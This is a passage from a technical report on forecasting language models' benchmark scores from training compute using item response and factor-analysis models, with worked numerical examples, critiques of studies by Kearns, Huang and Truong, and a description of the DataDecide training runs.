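A forecaster who calibrates on family A sees no sign of a second ability, because the two abilities are always equal in that family. Applying the curves fitted to family A to family B at θ = 3 gives 84.2%, which is 27 points too high, and all of the error is on the harder items.

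A second ability does not always make the forecast wrong. If the forecaster calibrates the two-parameter curve on family B, the reasoning items get d = 0.2 and z = 10. These values reproduce the items' slow rise exactly, and the forecast for a larger model in family B is correct. A single θ fails when the abilities are related differently in the target model than in the calibration models. The one-parameter curve fails even within family B, because it cannot give the reasoning items a gentler slope.

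### The multidimensional curve

A multidimensional item response model gives each model K abilities and each item a loading on each of them. The loadings of item j form a vector (d_j1, …, d_jK), which takes the place of the single discrimination:

P_ij = σ(d_j1 θ_i1 + … + d_jK θ_iK + h_j)

With one ability, the intercept h_j equals −d_j z_j and the formula reduces to the two-parameter curve. With two abilities, an item no longer has a single difficulty. If both loadings are 1 and h = −2, models with abilities (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have an even chance of answering correctly. Psychometricians call this form compensatory because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other.

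The forecaster has to choose a zero and a unit for the scale, and with several abilities also has to choose the directions of the axes, because rotating all abilities and loadings together doesn't change any probability. The names researchers give to abilities therefore depend partly on the rotation they chose.

### Factor analysis

An item-level fit with several abilities needs many parameters, so most researchers start from whole-benchmark scores and use factor analysis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, writes the basic equation for one model as

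x = Lf + e

Here x lists the model's scores on all the benchmarks, f lists its values on a few hidden factors, L contains the loading of each benchmark on each factor, and e is an error specific to each benchmark. A factor is the benchmark-level counterpart of an ability. If one factor explains everything the benchmarks share, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Fitting the model means looking for loadings that reproduce the whole table of correlations. Exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading, while in confirmatory factor analysis the researcher sets some of them to zero in advance to test a theory.

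Principal component analysis, a similar method, leaves out e, so it treats a benchmark's quirks, such as its required answer format, as part of what the benchmarks share. Ruan and colleagues used three principal components as abilities in observational scaling laws, which use benchmark scores in place of compute.

A scree plot helps to choose the number of factors by showing the eigenvalues of the correlation table in descending order. Each eigenvalue measures how much variation lies along one independent direction. For ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.6, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4 and the other nine are 0.4, so the plot drops sharply after one factor. Real plots slope more gently. Horn's parallel analysis removes the need to judge the cutoff by eye, because it keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those of random data of the same size.

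Fit indices measure how closely the correlations implied by the factors match the observed ones. By convention, a fit is acceptable if the comparative fit index (CFI) is at least 0.90 and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is at most 0.10, and excellent if CFI is at least 0.95 and RMSEA is at most 0.06. Both indices can make the fit of a model with many parameters look better than it is. The parsimonious indices AIC and BIC correct for this, and lower values are better.

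These tools often disagree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed their 134 models with complete results in two ways. They first estimated one ability per benchmark and factor-analyzed the eight abilities, then fitted the multidimensional curve directly to 5,055 items. For the held-out column, they calibrated the items on four-fifths of the models and computed the probability of the remaining models' answers.

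| Number of abilities | Variance explained (benchmark level) | Held-out log-likelihood (item level) | AIC (item level) | BIC (item level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | −281,521 | 552,807 | 582,104 |
| 2 | 69% | −266,803 | 526,926 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 77% | −260,009 | 514,439 | 573,025 |
| 4 | not reported | −257,724 | 509,751 | 582,976 |

BIC is lowest at two abilities, AIC is still falling at four, and the held-out gain shrinks with each added ability. At the benchmark level, CFI and one version of parallel analysis supported three factors, another version supported two, and RMSEA was unsatisfactory throughout. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used three but are confident only that there are at least two. One is clearly too few for these benchmarks. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal. Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, so abilities on HarmBench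 and OR-Bench-Hard correlate negatively. A forecast that raised a single "safety ability" would predict gains on both benchmarks, even though they tend to move in opposite directions.

### Early results on capability benchmarks

The first studies of capability benchmarks found that scores had much more in common. Ilić reported one dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard and on GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tests. Ilić and Gignac followed with *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which took its hypotheses from a theory of human intelligence. According to Kearns's summary, they started with 3,862 models from the leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. The factors they had predicted from human testing did not fit the scores, but a statistical model with a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge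 and reading did, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.984. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. Models with more parameters scored higher on it, with diminishing returns, but a flexible curve in model size explained only 25% of its variation.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors in HELM results for 29 models with between 410 million and 530 billion parameters. They labelled the factors language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which they attributed to the small sample. With 34 tasks and only 29 models, many different sets of loadings would reproduce the correlations about equally well, so three is a weak estimate of the number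 of factors.

Kipnis and colleagues (2025) built metabench, a shortened version of several capability benchmarks, with the same two stages that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues later used for safety. One factor was enough to account for the benchmark abilities. This does not rule out several abilities within one benchmark, because the first stage assumes each benchmark measures only one.

### Model size as the hidden factor

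Kearns objects that language models, unlike people, have a visible design parameter, size, that raises almost all their scores. If large models beat small ones on everything, benchmarks will correlate for that reason alone, and factor analysis will find a dominant factor that mostly reflects size.

The thesis tests this on 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with parameter counts from below 1 billion to above 140 billion. The scores come from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier models did worse than the average human rater. The subtasks include spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a logistic curve in log parameter count to each subtask's scores and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70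 to 9.34, and parallel analysis suggested six factors instead of five.

An ordinary five-factor analysis of the raw scores gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance, and log parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor. These figures support a weaker claim than the one Kearns makes, because removing the effect of size lowers the first eigenvalue by only a fifth and parameter count leaves more than half of the variation in the dominant factor unexplained. The unexplained part could reflect a real general ability or other inputs that raise all scores, such as more training tokens, better data or more careful fine-tuning.

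Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, puts size into the equations. In this report's notation, with n_i for the number of parameters of model i and s_ij for its accuracy on subtask j, it has three parts:

1. Size drives each ability: θ_ik = w_k log n_i + u_ik, where u_ik is the part of the ability that size does not explain.
2. Abilities drive a transformed score: y_ij = L_j1 θ_i1 + … + L_jK θ_iK + e_ij, where e_ij is measurement error.
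3. The transformed score is y_ij = z_j + (1/d_j) log[(s_ij − c_j)/(1 − s_ij)], which is the three-parameter curve solved for ability.

The third part treats a whole subtask as one item, so it assumes all its questions are equally hard. It also magnifies small differences just above the guessing floor, where weak models' scores are mostly noise.

The table compares two five-factor models of the transformed scores.

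| Model | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 | 222,703 |
| Structured capabilities | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 | 219,439 |

AIC and BIC favor the structured model by about 3,300 points, so size helps predict scores. Its direct fit indices are slightly worse, as one would expect if size affects some subtasks in ways that the five abilities do not capture. Such effects would matter for a forecast that assumes compute affects scores only through θ.

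In the structured model, the dominant factor was replaced by three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Ordinary factor analysis of the transformed scores, with no information about size, gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation split the factor and adding size changed almost nothing. The split is therefore not good evidence for Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size. Rotation can also move variance between factors without changing the fit, so these shares are a poor guide to how many abilities there are. Factor analysis is better run on transformed scores or on items, because raw percentages can exaggerate the dominance of one factor.

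The three factors also start to rise at different model sizes. Simple counting and parsing tasks improve first, tasks such as detecting sarcasm improve later, and tasks that require tracking a changing state improve mainly in the largest models.

### Predicting a hidden subtask

In a second experiment, Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the hidden subtask on the 80% of models that scored lowest on it and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The baselines were the principal components used in observational scaling laws and a linear fit on log parameter count. The table gives the average squared error on the transformed scale, not in percentage points.

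| Predictor | Lowest 80% of models | Top 20% of models |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

The structured model had lower test error than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.637). That p-value matches a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Pairing the errors by subtask gives about 0.18, which is still not significant. One subtask, answering questions about sequences of events in time, accounts for 70% of the gap in average error. Without it, the averages are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that modeling measurement error improves prediction.

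This is also a different problem from forecasting an untrained model's scores, because both ability-based methods used the target models' scores on 18 other subtasks. Only the line fitted to parameter count could be used before training, and its error was about three times the structured model's.

Parameter count is a rough substitute for compute. A model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, but both have the same n. Some of what Kearns's model attributes to u_ik may therefore be due to compute, so the thesis probably understates how much scale explains. Many of the 4,395 models are probably fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. Ilić and Gignac discarded most of their sample for that reason, while Kearns dropped only the 181 models with incomplete results. These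 near-copies probably inflate the structured model's 3,300-point advantage in AIC and BIC. The subtasks are also all multiple choice and come from one collection.

### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested the one-ability assumption inside a single benchmark. ACPBench-Hard has 1,040 items in eight subtasks about planning problems, which require a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal. Some subtasks ask which actions are possible now or what an action changes. Others ask whether a fact or an action could ever become possible, or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan. To compare models of ability, they used nine language models under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and working with files as a scratchpad. They counted each of the 27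 combinations as one respondent.

Huang and colleagues compared the one-parameter curve with two ways of combining abilities. One was additive. The other was noncompensatory, which multiplies a separate chance of success for each ability:

P_ij = σ(θ_i1 − z_j1) · σ(θ_i2 − z_j2)

A high level of one ability cannot make up for a low level of the other, because the model multiplies the two probabilities. For an item with both difficulties at 1, a respondent with abilities (4, 0) has a 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.26 chance of answering correctly, while a respondent with abilities (2, 2) has a 0.53 chance.

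| Model | Held-out loss per answer | Held-out accuracy | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two abilities, additive | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two abilities, multiplied | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |

Three and four multiplied abilities lowered the held-out loss slightly further, to 0.321 and 0.319, but AIC and BIC were worse.

The additive model was bound to fail here because Huang and colleagues set every loading to 1. The two abilities then enter the formula only as their sum, which is a single number for each respondent, so this is the one-ability model with extra parameters. The comparison therefore cannot show that planning abilities fail to compensate for each other, because it did not include a proper additive model with free loadings. It also left out a one-ability model with varying discriminations, which can absorb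 some differences in growth.

The BIC result is also sensitive to the choice of sample size. The multiplied model adds 1,089 parameters and raises twice the log-likelihood by about 2,440. The published BIC values imply a sample size of nine, the number of language models, which makes the penalty about 2,390. With all 27 respondents, the penalty would be about 3,590 and the one-ability model would have the lower BIC. The held-out loss is better evidence, but the held-out answers were chosen at random from the matrix, so the model was fitted to other answers from every respondent.

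The strongest evidence for two abilities is that they respond differently to model size. Across models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the first ability, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, rose by 4.34 per unit of log parameter count, while the second, structural enumeration, rose by 0.07. Step-by-step reasoning raised the first by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39. The abilities also responded differently when the researchers supplied a complete list of the facts that could become true. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B on questions about reachable facts rose from 55% to 70%, and only the second ability increased.

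Family B in the opening example shows this pattern. A forecaster who extrapolated one planning ability from small models could predict gains on the enumeration questions that don't occur. It is less certain how long the second ability stays flat. On the hardest subtask, finding an action that can never become possible, models got only 2.9% of items right when they had to write the answer, and an ability is hard to measure when nearly all answers are wrong. The study included no proprietary models, so larger ones may behave differently.

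### How the sample of models changes the answer

The number of factors depends on the models in the sample as well as on the questions. Suppose each of ten subtask scores is the sum of a shared effect of size and a separate part with variance 1. In a sample with a wide range of sizes, the shared effect might have a variance of 4, so any two subtasks correlate at 4/5 = 0.8 and the first eigenvalue is 8.2 out of 10. If the researcher keeps only models of similar size and the shared variance falls to 0.25, the correlation is 0.2 and the first eigenvalue is 2.8. One factor now looks much less adequate, although the questions are the same. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the change was similar but milder.

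If a sample contains only weak models that all guess on a group of questions, their scores on those questions differ only by chance, and the ability the questions measure doesn't appear as a factor. Kearns's third factor, which rises mainly in the largest models, would have been hard to find in a sample of small ones. A forecaster who calibrates on small models can therefore find a single ability and still be wrong about a large model's scores. In Kearns's experiment, all three predictors had their largest test errors on time sequences and on "web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth.

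Near-copies also distort the count, because a hundred fine-tuned versions of one base model share its strengths and gaps and can produce a factor that separates that family from the others. Developers also tend to publish the models that did well in their own tests, and the population changes quickly, so Kearns doubts that factors found in one year's models will be stable in the next. A useful check for a forecast is to estimate the loadings from the weaker models and see whether they still describe the stronger ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out models at random, which does not test this.

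## Linking ability to training compute, with a worked forecast

A forecaster fits the line θ = α + β·log10 C to smaller models of the same family, then uses it to predict the target model's ability θ from its training compute C. With a slope β of 1.2, ability rises by 0.36 for each doubling of compute, because log10 2 is 0.301. This section works out what the line implies for each question, assuming the relation is linear. The next section covers the evidence for that assumption.

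### The compute at which each item becomes an even chance

Substituting the line into the two-parameter curve gives the chance of success on item j as a function of compute:

P_j(C) = σ(d_j(α + β·log10 C − z_j))

The chance is one half when the expression inside σ is zero, which happens when α + β·log10 C = z_j. Solving for compute gives the item's even-chance compute, C*:

log10 C*_j = (z_j − α)/β

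It follows that α − z_j = −β·log10 C*_j. Putting this back into the curve leaves only two numbers per item:

P_j(C) = σ(d_jβ(log10 C − log10 C*_j))

The product d_jβ is the item's steepness in compute. At C*, the chance of success rises at a rate of d_jβ/4 per tenfold increase in compute. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes 4.39/(d_jβ) tenfold increases, because the log-odds must rise by 2·ln 9 ≈ 4.39.

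Even-chance compute is easier to interpret than difficulty because it does not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the ability scale. Stanford AIMS Lab calls a statement about measurements meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted change of scale. "Item 7 needs ten times as much compute as item 3" is meaningful in this sense, as is any statement about d_jβ. A statement about β alone is not, because doubling all the abilities doubles β. The line relating ability to log compute stays straight under a new zero or unit, but not if one end of the ability scale is stretched more than the other. Replacing the logistic function with a differently shaped curve would stretch the scale in this way, so "ability is linear in log compute" is partly a claim about the item curves.

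If all the models come from one family and lie exactly on the line, the answers determine only C* and d_jβ for each item. The forecast is then the same as fitting a separate logistic regression on log compute to every item, so including ability adds nothing. Ability becomes useful when a second family answers the same items, because that family needs only its own α and β, while separate regressions would need two new numbers for every item. If the second family has the same slope of 1.2 and an intercept 0.6 higher, every item's even-chance compute is lower by 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 on the log scale, a factor of about 3.2.

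### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster has three models of one family, trained with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and a benchmark of five items with no guessing floor. The fitted line is

θ = 1.2·(log10 C − 23)

so β = 1.2 and α = −27.6. That intercept looks extreme only because it is the ability the line gives at 1 FLOP. Writing the line around 10²³ FLOP, where ability is 0, avoids this. For item D in the table below, the even-chance compute is (1.5 + 27.6)/1.2 = 24.25 on the log scale.

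| Item | Discrimination d | Difficulty z | Even-chance compute (FLOP) | Steepness d·β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 10^21.3 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 10^22.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10^23.4 | 1.8 |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | 10^24.25 | 2.4 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 10^25.5 | 1.2 |

Item D is the steepest. The chance of success on it rises from 10% to 90% over a 68-fold increase in compute, compared with about a 4,600-fold increase for item E.

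The forecaster now forecasts the accuracy of two models, one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Llama 2 70B took, and one trained with 10²⁵. The line gives them abilities of 1.2 and 2.4. The next table lists each model's chance of success on each of the five items, and the average, in percent.

| Compute | θ | A | B | C | D | E | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (fitted) | −2.4 | 40.1 | 13.0 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 11.0 |
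| 10²² (fitted) | −1.2 | 69.0 | 33.2 | 7.2 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 22.3 |
| 10²³ (fitted) | 0 | 88.1 | 62.2 | 32.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 38.4 |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 1.2 | 96.1 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 35.4 | 14.2 | 60.9 |
| 10²⁵ (forecast) | 2.4 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 85.8 | 35.4 | 81.9 |

The forecast scores are 60.9% at 10²⁴ and 81.9% at 10²⁵. As a rough check, three of the five items have an even-chance compute below 10²⁴ and four have one below 10²⁵, which gives 60% and 80%.

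A straight line through the three fitted accuracies would forecast 51.3% and 65.0% instead, and it would pass 100% before 10²⁸ FLOP. The item curves give higher forecasts because items C and D are about to become solvable. However, items D and E provide 68% of the forecast gain between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and every fitted model has less than a 5% chance of solving either.

### Latent regression

Statisticians call a regression inside an item response model a latent regression, because the outcome is a quantity that nobody observes directly. In Wilson and De Boeck's *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, a textbook chapter, ability is a weighted sum of known properties of the test taker plus a remainder. With compute as the only property, this becomes

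θ_i = α + β·log10 C_i + ε_i

where ε_i is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The chapter credits the one-parameter version to Verhelst and Eggen (1989) and Zwinderman (1991), and similar work with discriminations to Mislevy (1987).

In Wilson and De Boeck's example, 316 respondents answered 24 questions about how they would react to frustrating situations. Using gender and a score for angry temperament to predict the tendency to verbal aggression reduced its unexplained variance only from 1.98 to 1.84. The temperament effect was clearly different from zero (0.057 per point, with a standard error of 0.016), but it would be useless for predicting an individual's tendency. A compute forecast needs a much stronger predictor.

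The remainder ε_i matters even when it is small. A model that omits it treats thousands of answers from one language model as independent evidence about the slope, so the slope looks far more certain than it is. Including ε_i makes the number of language models limit the precision. For three of them spaced a factor of ten apart in training compute, the standard error of β is at least τ/√2, however many questions they answer. If τ is 0.3, that is 0.21, which is large for a slope of 1.2.

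Latent regression is one kind of explanatory item response model. Predictors in these models can be properties of the test taker, the item, or a pairing of the two (De Boeck and Wilson, 2018, *Explanatory Response Models*). Ordinary regression software can fit the simpler versions, and *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* (De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues, 2011) shows how to do this in R. A two-parameter version needs more specialized software because it multiplies an unknown discrimination by an unknown ability.

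### Fitting the line jointly or in steps

A joint fit, also called one-step estimation, estimates the items and the line together. It maximizes

L = Π_i ∫ [Π_j P_j(θ)^Y_ij (1 − P_j(θ))^(1 − Y_ij)] φ(θ; α + β·log10 C_i, τ²) dθ

This is the marginal likelihood from calibration, except that each model's ability distribution φ is centered on that model's point on the line instead of on a common mean.

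Two-step estimation first fits the item parameters without using compute. It then fixes them and maximizes the same likelihood over α, β and τ. A third procedure, the simplest and probably the most common, is to calibrate the items, compute one ability score for each model, and run an ordinary regression of the scores on log compute. *Two-step estimation of latent trait models* (Kuha and Bakk, 2023) calls this the naive three-step method.

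The joint fit uses all the information at once, but it lets compute influence the item parameters. If the trend in ability is really curved, the fit can partly hide the curve by adjusting difficulties and discriminations until the abilities look straighter. Kuha and Bakk use an older term for this, interpretational confounding, in which the meaning of the hidden variable depends on the predictors. They expect the problem to be milder for continuous abilities than for sorting people into types, but it would still weaken any test of the straight line. A forecaster can avoid it by calibrating the items without compute.

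Kuha and Bakk compared the three procedures on simulated questionnaires with 4 or 8 yes-or-no items per ability and 200 or 1,000 respondents. They regressed one ability on another and simulated each of 48 settings 1,000 times. With 1,000 respondents, joint and two-step estimates of the slope were equally good. With 200, they differed noticeably only when there were four weak items that most respondents answered the same way. Abilities that were far from normally distributed did not noticeably bias the two-step slope. This is reassuring for language models, whose sizes are rarely normally distributed, although calibration sets often contain fewer than 200 models.

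A drawback of fixing the item parameters is that the calculated standard error leaves out their uncertainty. When the true slope was 0.632, 95% confidence intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the true value only about 65–74% of the time. Part of the missing uncertainty concerns the unit of the ability scale and does not affect a forecast, because the unit cancels in d_jβ, but the rest does affect it.

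### How shrinkage flattens the slope

The naive method goes wrong when the ability scores include a prior. A score computed as the average or most probable ability, given the answers and a standard normal prior, lies between the ability suggested by the answers alone and the prior mean of 0. If the test has information I at the model's ability, the score is approximately

score ≈ λ·θ, where λ = I/(I + 1)

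A long, well-targeted test has a large I, so λ is close to 1. A short test, or one whose questions are much too hard for the model, has a small I, which pulls the score strongly towards 0. This usually happens with the smallest models in a compute ladder.

Suppose the benchmark in the worked example had 100 items, with 20 items like each of A to E. The information at the three fitted abilities would be about 7.8, 12.4 and 21.1. The ability scores would be about −2.13, −1.11 and 0 instead of −2.4, −1.2 and 0, so the slope would fall from 1.2 to 1.06 and the forecast at 10²⁴ FLOP from 60.9% to 57.7%. With only 20 items, the slope would be about 0.73 and the forecast about 50%.

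Shrinkage does harm when shrunken abilities are combined with item parameters that have not shrunk. If the difficulties shrank by the same factor, only the unit of the scale would change.

In Kuha and Bakk's simulations with a true slope of 0.632, four items per ability and 200 respondents, the naive estimate was too low by 0.223 in one typical setting. Raising the number of respondents to 1,000 did not help (the estimate was too low by 0.244), but doubling the number of items to eight cut the shortfall to 0.142 in the smaller sample. Across all the settings with this slope, the naive method underestimated it by 14% to 50%. Their predictor was itself an estimated ability, while compute is known, but the results carry over because earlier work they cite implies that the bias comes from shrinking the outcome's scores, not the predictor's.

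The forecaster can avoid flattening the slope in two simple ways. One is to score models by maximum likelihood without a prior, which works as long as no model gets every item right or every item wrong. The other is to use the latent regression, which shrinks each model's ability estimate towards the value the regression line predicts from its compute instead of towards a common mean.

Penalties that seem harmless in the middle of the ability range can also have a larger effect at the top, where the strongest models matter most for extrapolating a trend. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, summarizes each system by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system has an even chance of completing. It estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the system's successes and failures, with regularization, a penalty that plays the same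 role as a prior. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the regularization lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

### What a wrong slope does to the forecast

Suppose the estimated slope in the worked example is 0.9 instead of 1.2, and the line still passes through the middle fitted model, at 10²² FLOP and θ = −1.2. Either shrinkage towards that model by a factor of 0.75 or an unlucky draw of three models could produce this line.

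| Compute | Accuracy with slope 1.2 | Accuracy with slope 0.9 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (fitted) | 11.0% | 13.4% | +2.4 |
| 10²² (fitted) | 22.3% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 10²³ (fitted) | 38.4% | 33.8% | −4.6 |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 60.9% | 48.9% | −12.0 |
| 10²⁵ (forecast) | 81.9% | 67.0% | −14.9 |

The error at 10²⁴ FLOP is more than twice as large as anywhere in the fitted range. It doesn't keep doubling, because accuracy is approaching its ceiling, but it is still too large to predict reliably whether the model would answer half the questions correctly.

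A slight bend in the line has a similar effect. Adding −0.1·(u² − 2/3) to the ability, where u = log10 C − 22, changes the three fitted abilities by less than 0.07, which few tests could detect. But the forecasts fall to 54.1% at 10²⁴ and 68.4% at 10²⁵.

The same thing happens with real data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis of METR's results, fits a Bayesian item response model with four different trends for ability. All four fit equally well and give similar estimates for past models, but they give very different forecasts for future ones. These trends are over time rather than compute, but the difficulty is the same. A model family with three or four sizes is even less likely to reveal a bend.

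### Items that no existing model solves

The second error is harder to see because it can occur even when the line is exactly right. In the worked example, the strongest fitted model has a 4.7% chance of answering either item D or item E correctly, since σ(2·(0 − 1.5)) and σ(1·(0 − 3)) both equal σ(−3). At 10²⁵ FLOP, the forecasts are 85.8% for D and 35.4% for E. This difference comes entirely from the items' discriminations, and the fitted models' answers provide little evidence of it. If each of the three fitted models answered each item once, there would be about an 89% chance that all three failed both items.

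If the forecaster wrongly gives both items the parameters of E, the accuracy forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 71.8%. If both wrongly get the parameters of D, it becomes 91.9%. The forecaster could not choose between these two versions by how well they fit, because they predict accuracies of 22.5% and 22.1% for the model at 10²² and the same accuracy for the model at 10²³.

The table gives the approximate number of right-or-wrong marks needed on each item to tell D from E, with all marks coming from models at one ability. The threshold is a gap in success rates of twice its standard error, assuming that the marks are independent.

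| Ability of the models answering | Chance on D | Chance on E | Marks needed per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.45% | 1.5% | 720 |
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | no number is enough |
| 1.2 | 35.4% | 14.2% | 31 |
| 2.4 | 85.8% | 35.4% | 6 |

The strongest fitted model is the least useful of all here, because the two curves cross at its ability.

Items that every model fails are worse still, because the failures only limit how easy the items can be. If ten models with θ = 0 all fail an item, the chance of success at that ability is probably below 26%, since ten failures in a row would otherwise happen less than 5% of the time. With a discrimination of 1, the chance at θ = 2.4 could then be anything from 0 to 79%. A hundred failures would lower the upper limit to 25%, but if the discrimination were 2, the limit after a hundred failures would be 79%.

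Suppose a forecaster drops the 10% of a benchmark's items that no model has solved, and forecasts 80% accuracy on the rest. The target model's accuracy on the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 72%, if it fails all the dropped items, to 82%, if it solves them all. Reporting that range is better than reporting 80%.

### Remedies

A forecaster who could see each model's exact probability of success could work out how steep each item is, even though every mark is 0. The log-odds of success for the three fitted models are −7.8, −5.4 and −3 on item D, and −5.4, −4.2 and −3 on item E. In practice, the difference in probability between the items is small. At 10²² FLOP it is one percentage point, the same size as the noise that Truong and colleagues added in their simulation. On a four-option question, guessing hides most of the remaining difference, because weak models' probabilities on both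 items settle near 25%. A model's very small probabilities may also depend more on the wording of an answer than on the model's knowledge.

When a model writes out its answer, repeated sampling can estimate its probability of answering correctly. Truong and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 samples per question. With 2,500 samples, the model at 10²² FLOP would solve item D about 11 times and item E about 37 times, which is enough to tell them apart. But they removed questions with extremely low success rates because, they argued, these do not separate models. That is reasonable for comparing the 12 models, but it removes the questions whose success rates are most likely to change when forecasting a stronger model.

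The last table suggests that **using stronger calibration models** is the most effective remedy, since six marks from able models are as informative as hundreds from weak ones. The models can come from other families, because the families share the item parameters. Two-step estimation allows different data in each step, as Kuha and Bakk point out, so models whose training compute is unknown can help to calibrate the items and then be left out when fitting the line. One drawback is that the questions that are hard for the strong models may differ from those that are hard for the target's family. This remedy also fails when forecasting the strongest model yet, because there is no abler model to calibrate with.

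**Priors on discrimination.** With almost no evidence about D and E, a prior gives both items a typical discrimination, such as the example's average of 1.3. If each item's chance of a correct answer stays at 4.7% at θ = 0, it becomes 53% at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the accuracy forecast is 78.8%, about three points too low. The predictions for both items are far off, but the errors partly cancel in the average. They cancel less if unsolved items as a group are steeper or flatter than solved ones, which can't be detected from the prior itself.

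When the models' answers cannot determine an item's difficulty, human ratings or the time a person needs to solve it can supply one. The forecaster regresses z on the rating or time for items that models do solve, then uses the fit to predict z for the others. This is the item side of an explanatory item response model. Knowing z also helps estimate d. If a model with θ = 0 has a 4.7% chance on item D and the rating correctly places D at z = 1.5, then d must be 3/1.5 = 2. This estimate is sensitive to errors in the rating. Placing D at z = 2 gives d = 1.5 and lowers the forecast chance of solving D at 10²⁵ FLOP from 85.8% to 64.6%.

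METR's tests depend on such a rating because they use the time a task takes humans as the measure of its difficulty. The rating is weakest for the longest tasks, where it matters most. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimates the rest. In the same update, increasing the number of these long tasks from 14 to 31, as part of a larger expansion of the test, helped narrow the uncertainty for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reducing the upper confidence limit from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

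## Testing the method on controlled training runs

A proper test of an item response forecast needs results from the large model as well as the small ones, so that researchers can compare the forecast with the outcome. It also needs several model families, because the method's main promise is that families share item parameters. Truong and colleagues found both in DataDecide, a public set of training runs that differ only in model size, training data and random seed.

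### The DataDecide models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small experiments identify the best training data for a larger model. They prepared 25 data mixtures, some of them well-known collections of web text and others altered versions, for example with the code removed or only the top-rated tenth of the documents kept. On each mixture they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data. The project used about 820,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours.

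Each mixture counts as a model family here. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so training a model with N parameters took 6 × N × 100N = 600N² FLOP. Training compute ranges from about 10¹⁶ FLOP for the smallest model to 7 × 10²⁰ for the largest, about 120 times less than for Llama 2 7B.

The ten benchmarks, all multiple choice, are MMLU, BoolQ, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge (both school science), OpenBookQA (elementary science), CommonsenseQA, PIQA (everyday physical tasks), SocialIQA (social situations), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a description) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Truong and colleagues took between 6 and 30 checkpoints from each run, depending on model size. The resulting response matrices have 6,612 rows and 37,682 columns.

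### The conventional route from compute to loss to accuracy

Truong and colleagues compared their method with one from Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. It first predicts a loss L for each benchmark, which measures how badly the model predicts the text of the correct answers, per byte. It then converts that loss to accuracy:

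1. L = A·C^(−g) + E
2. accuracy = b + a·σ(k(L₀ − L))

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The first formula has three fitted numbers (A, g and E) and the second has four (a, b, k and L₀), so each pairing of a family with a benchmark has seven. Bhagia and colleagues used five in the first step because they entered model size and training tokens separately.

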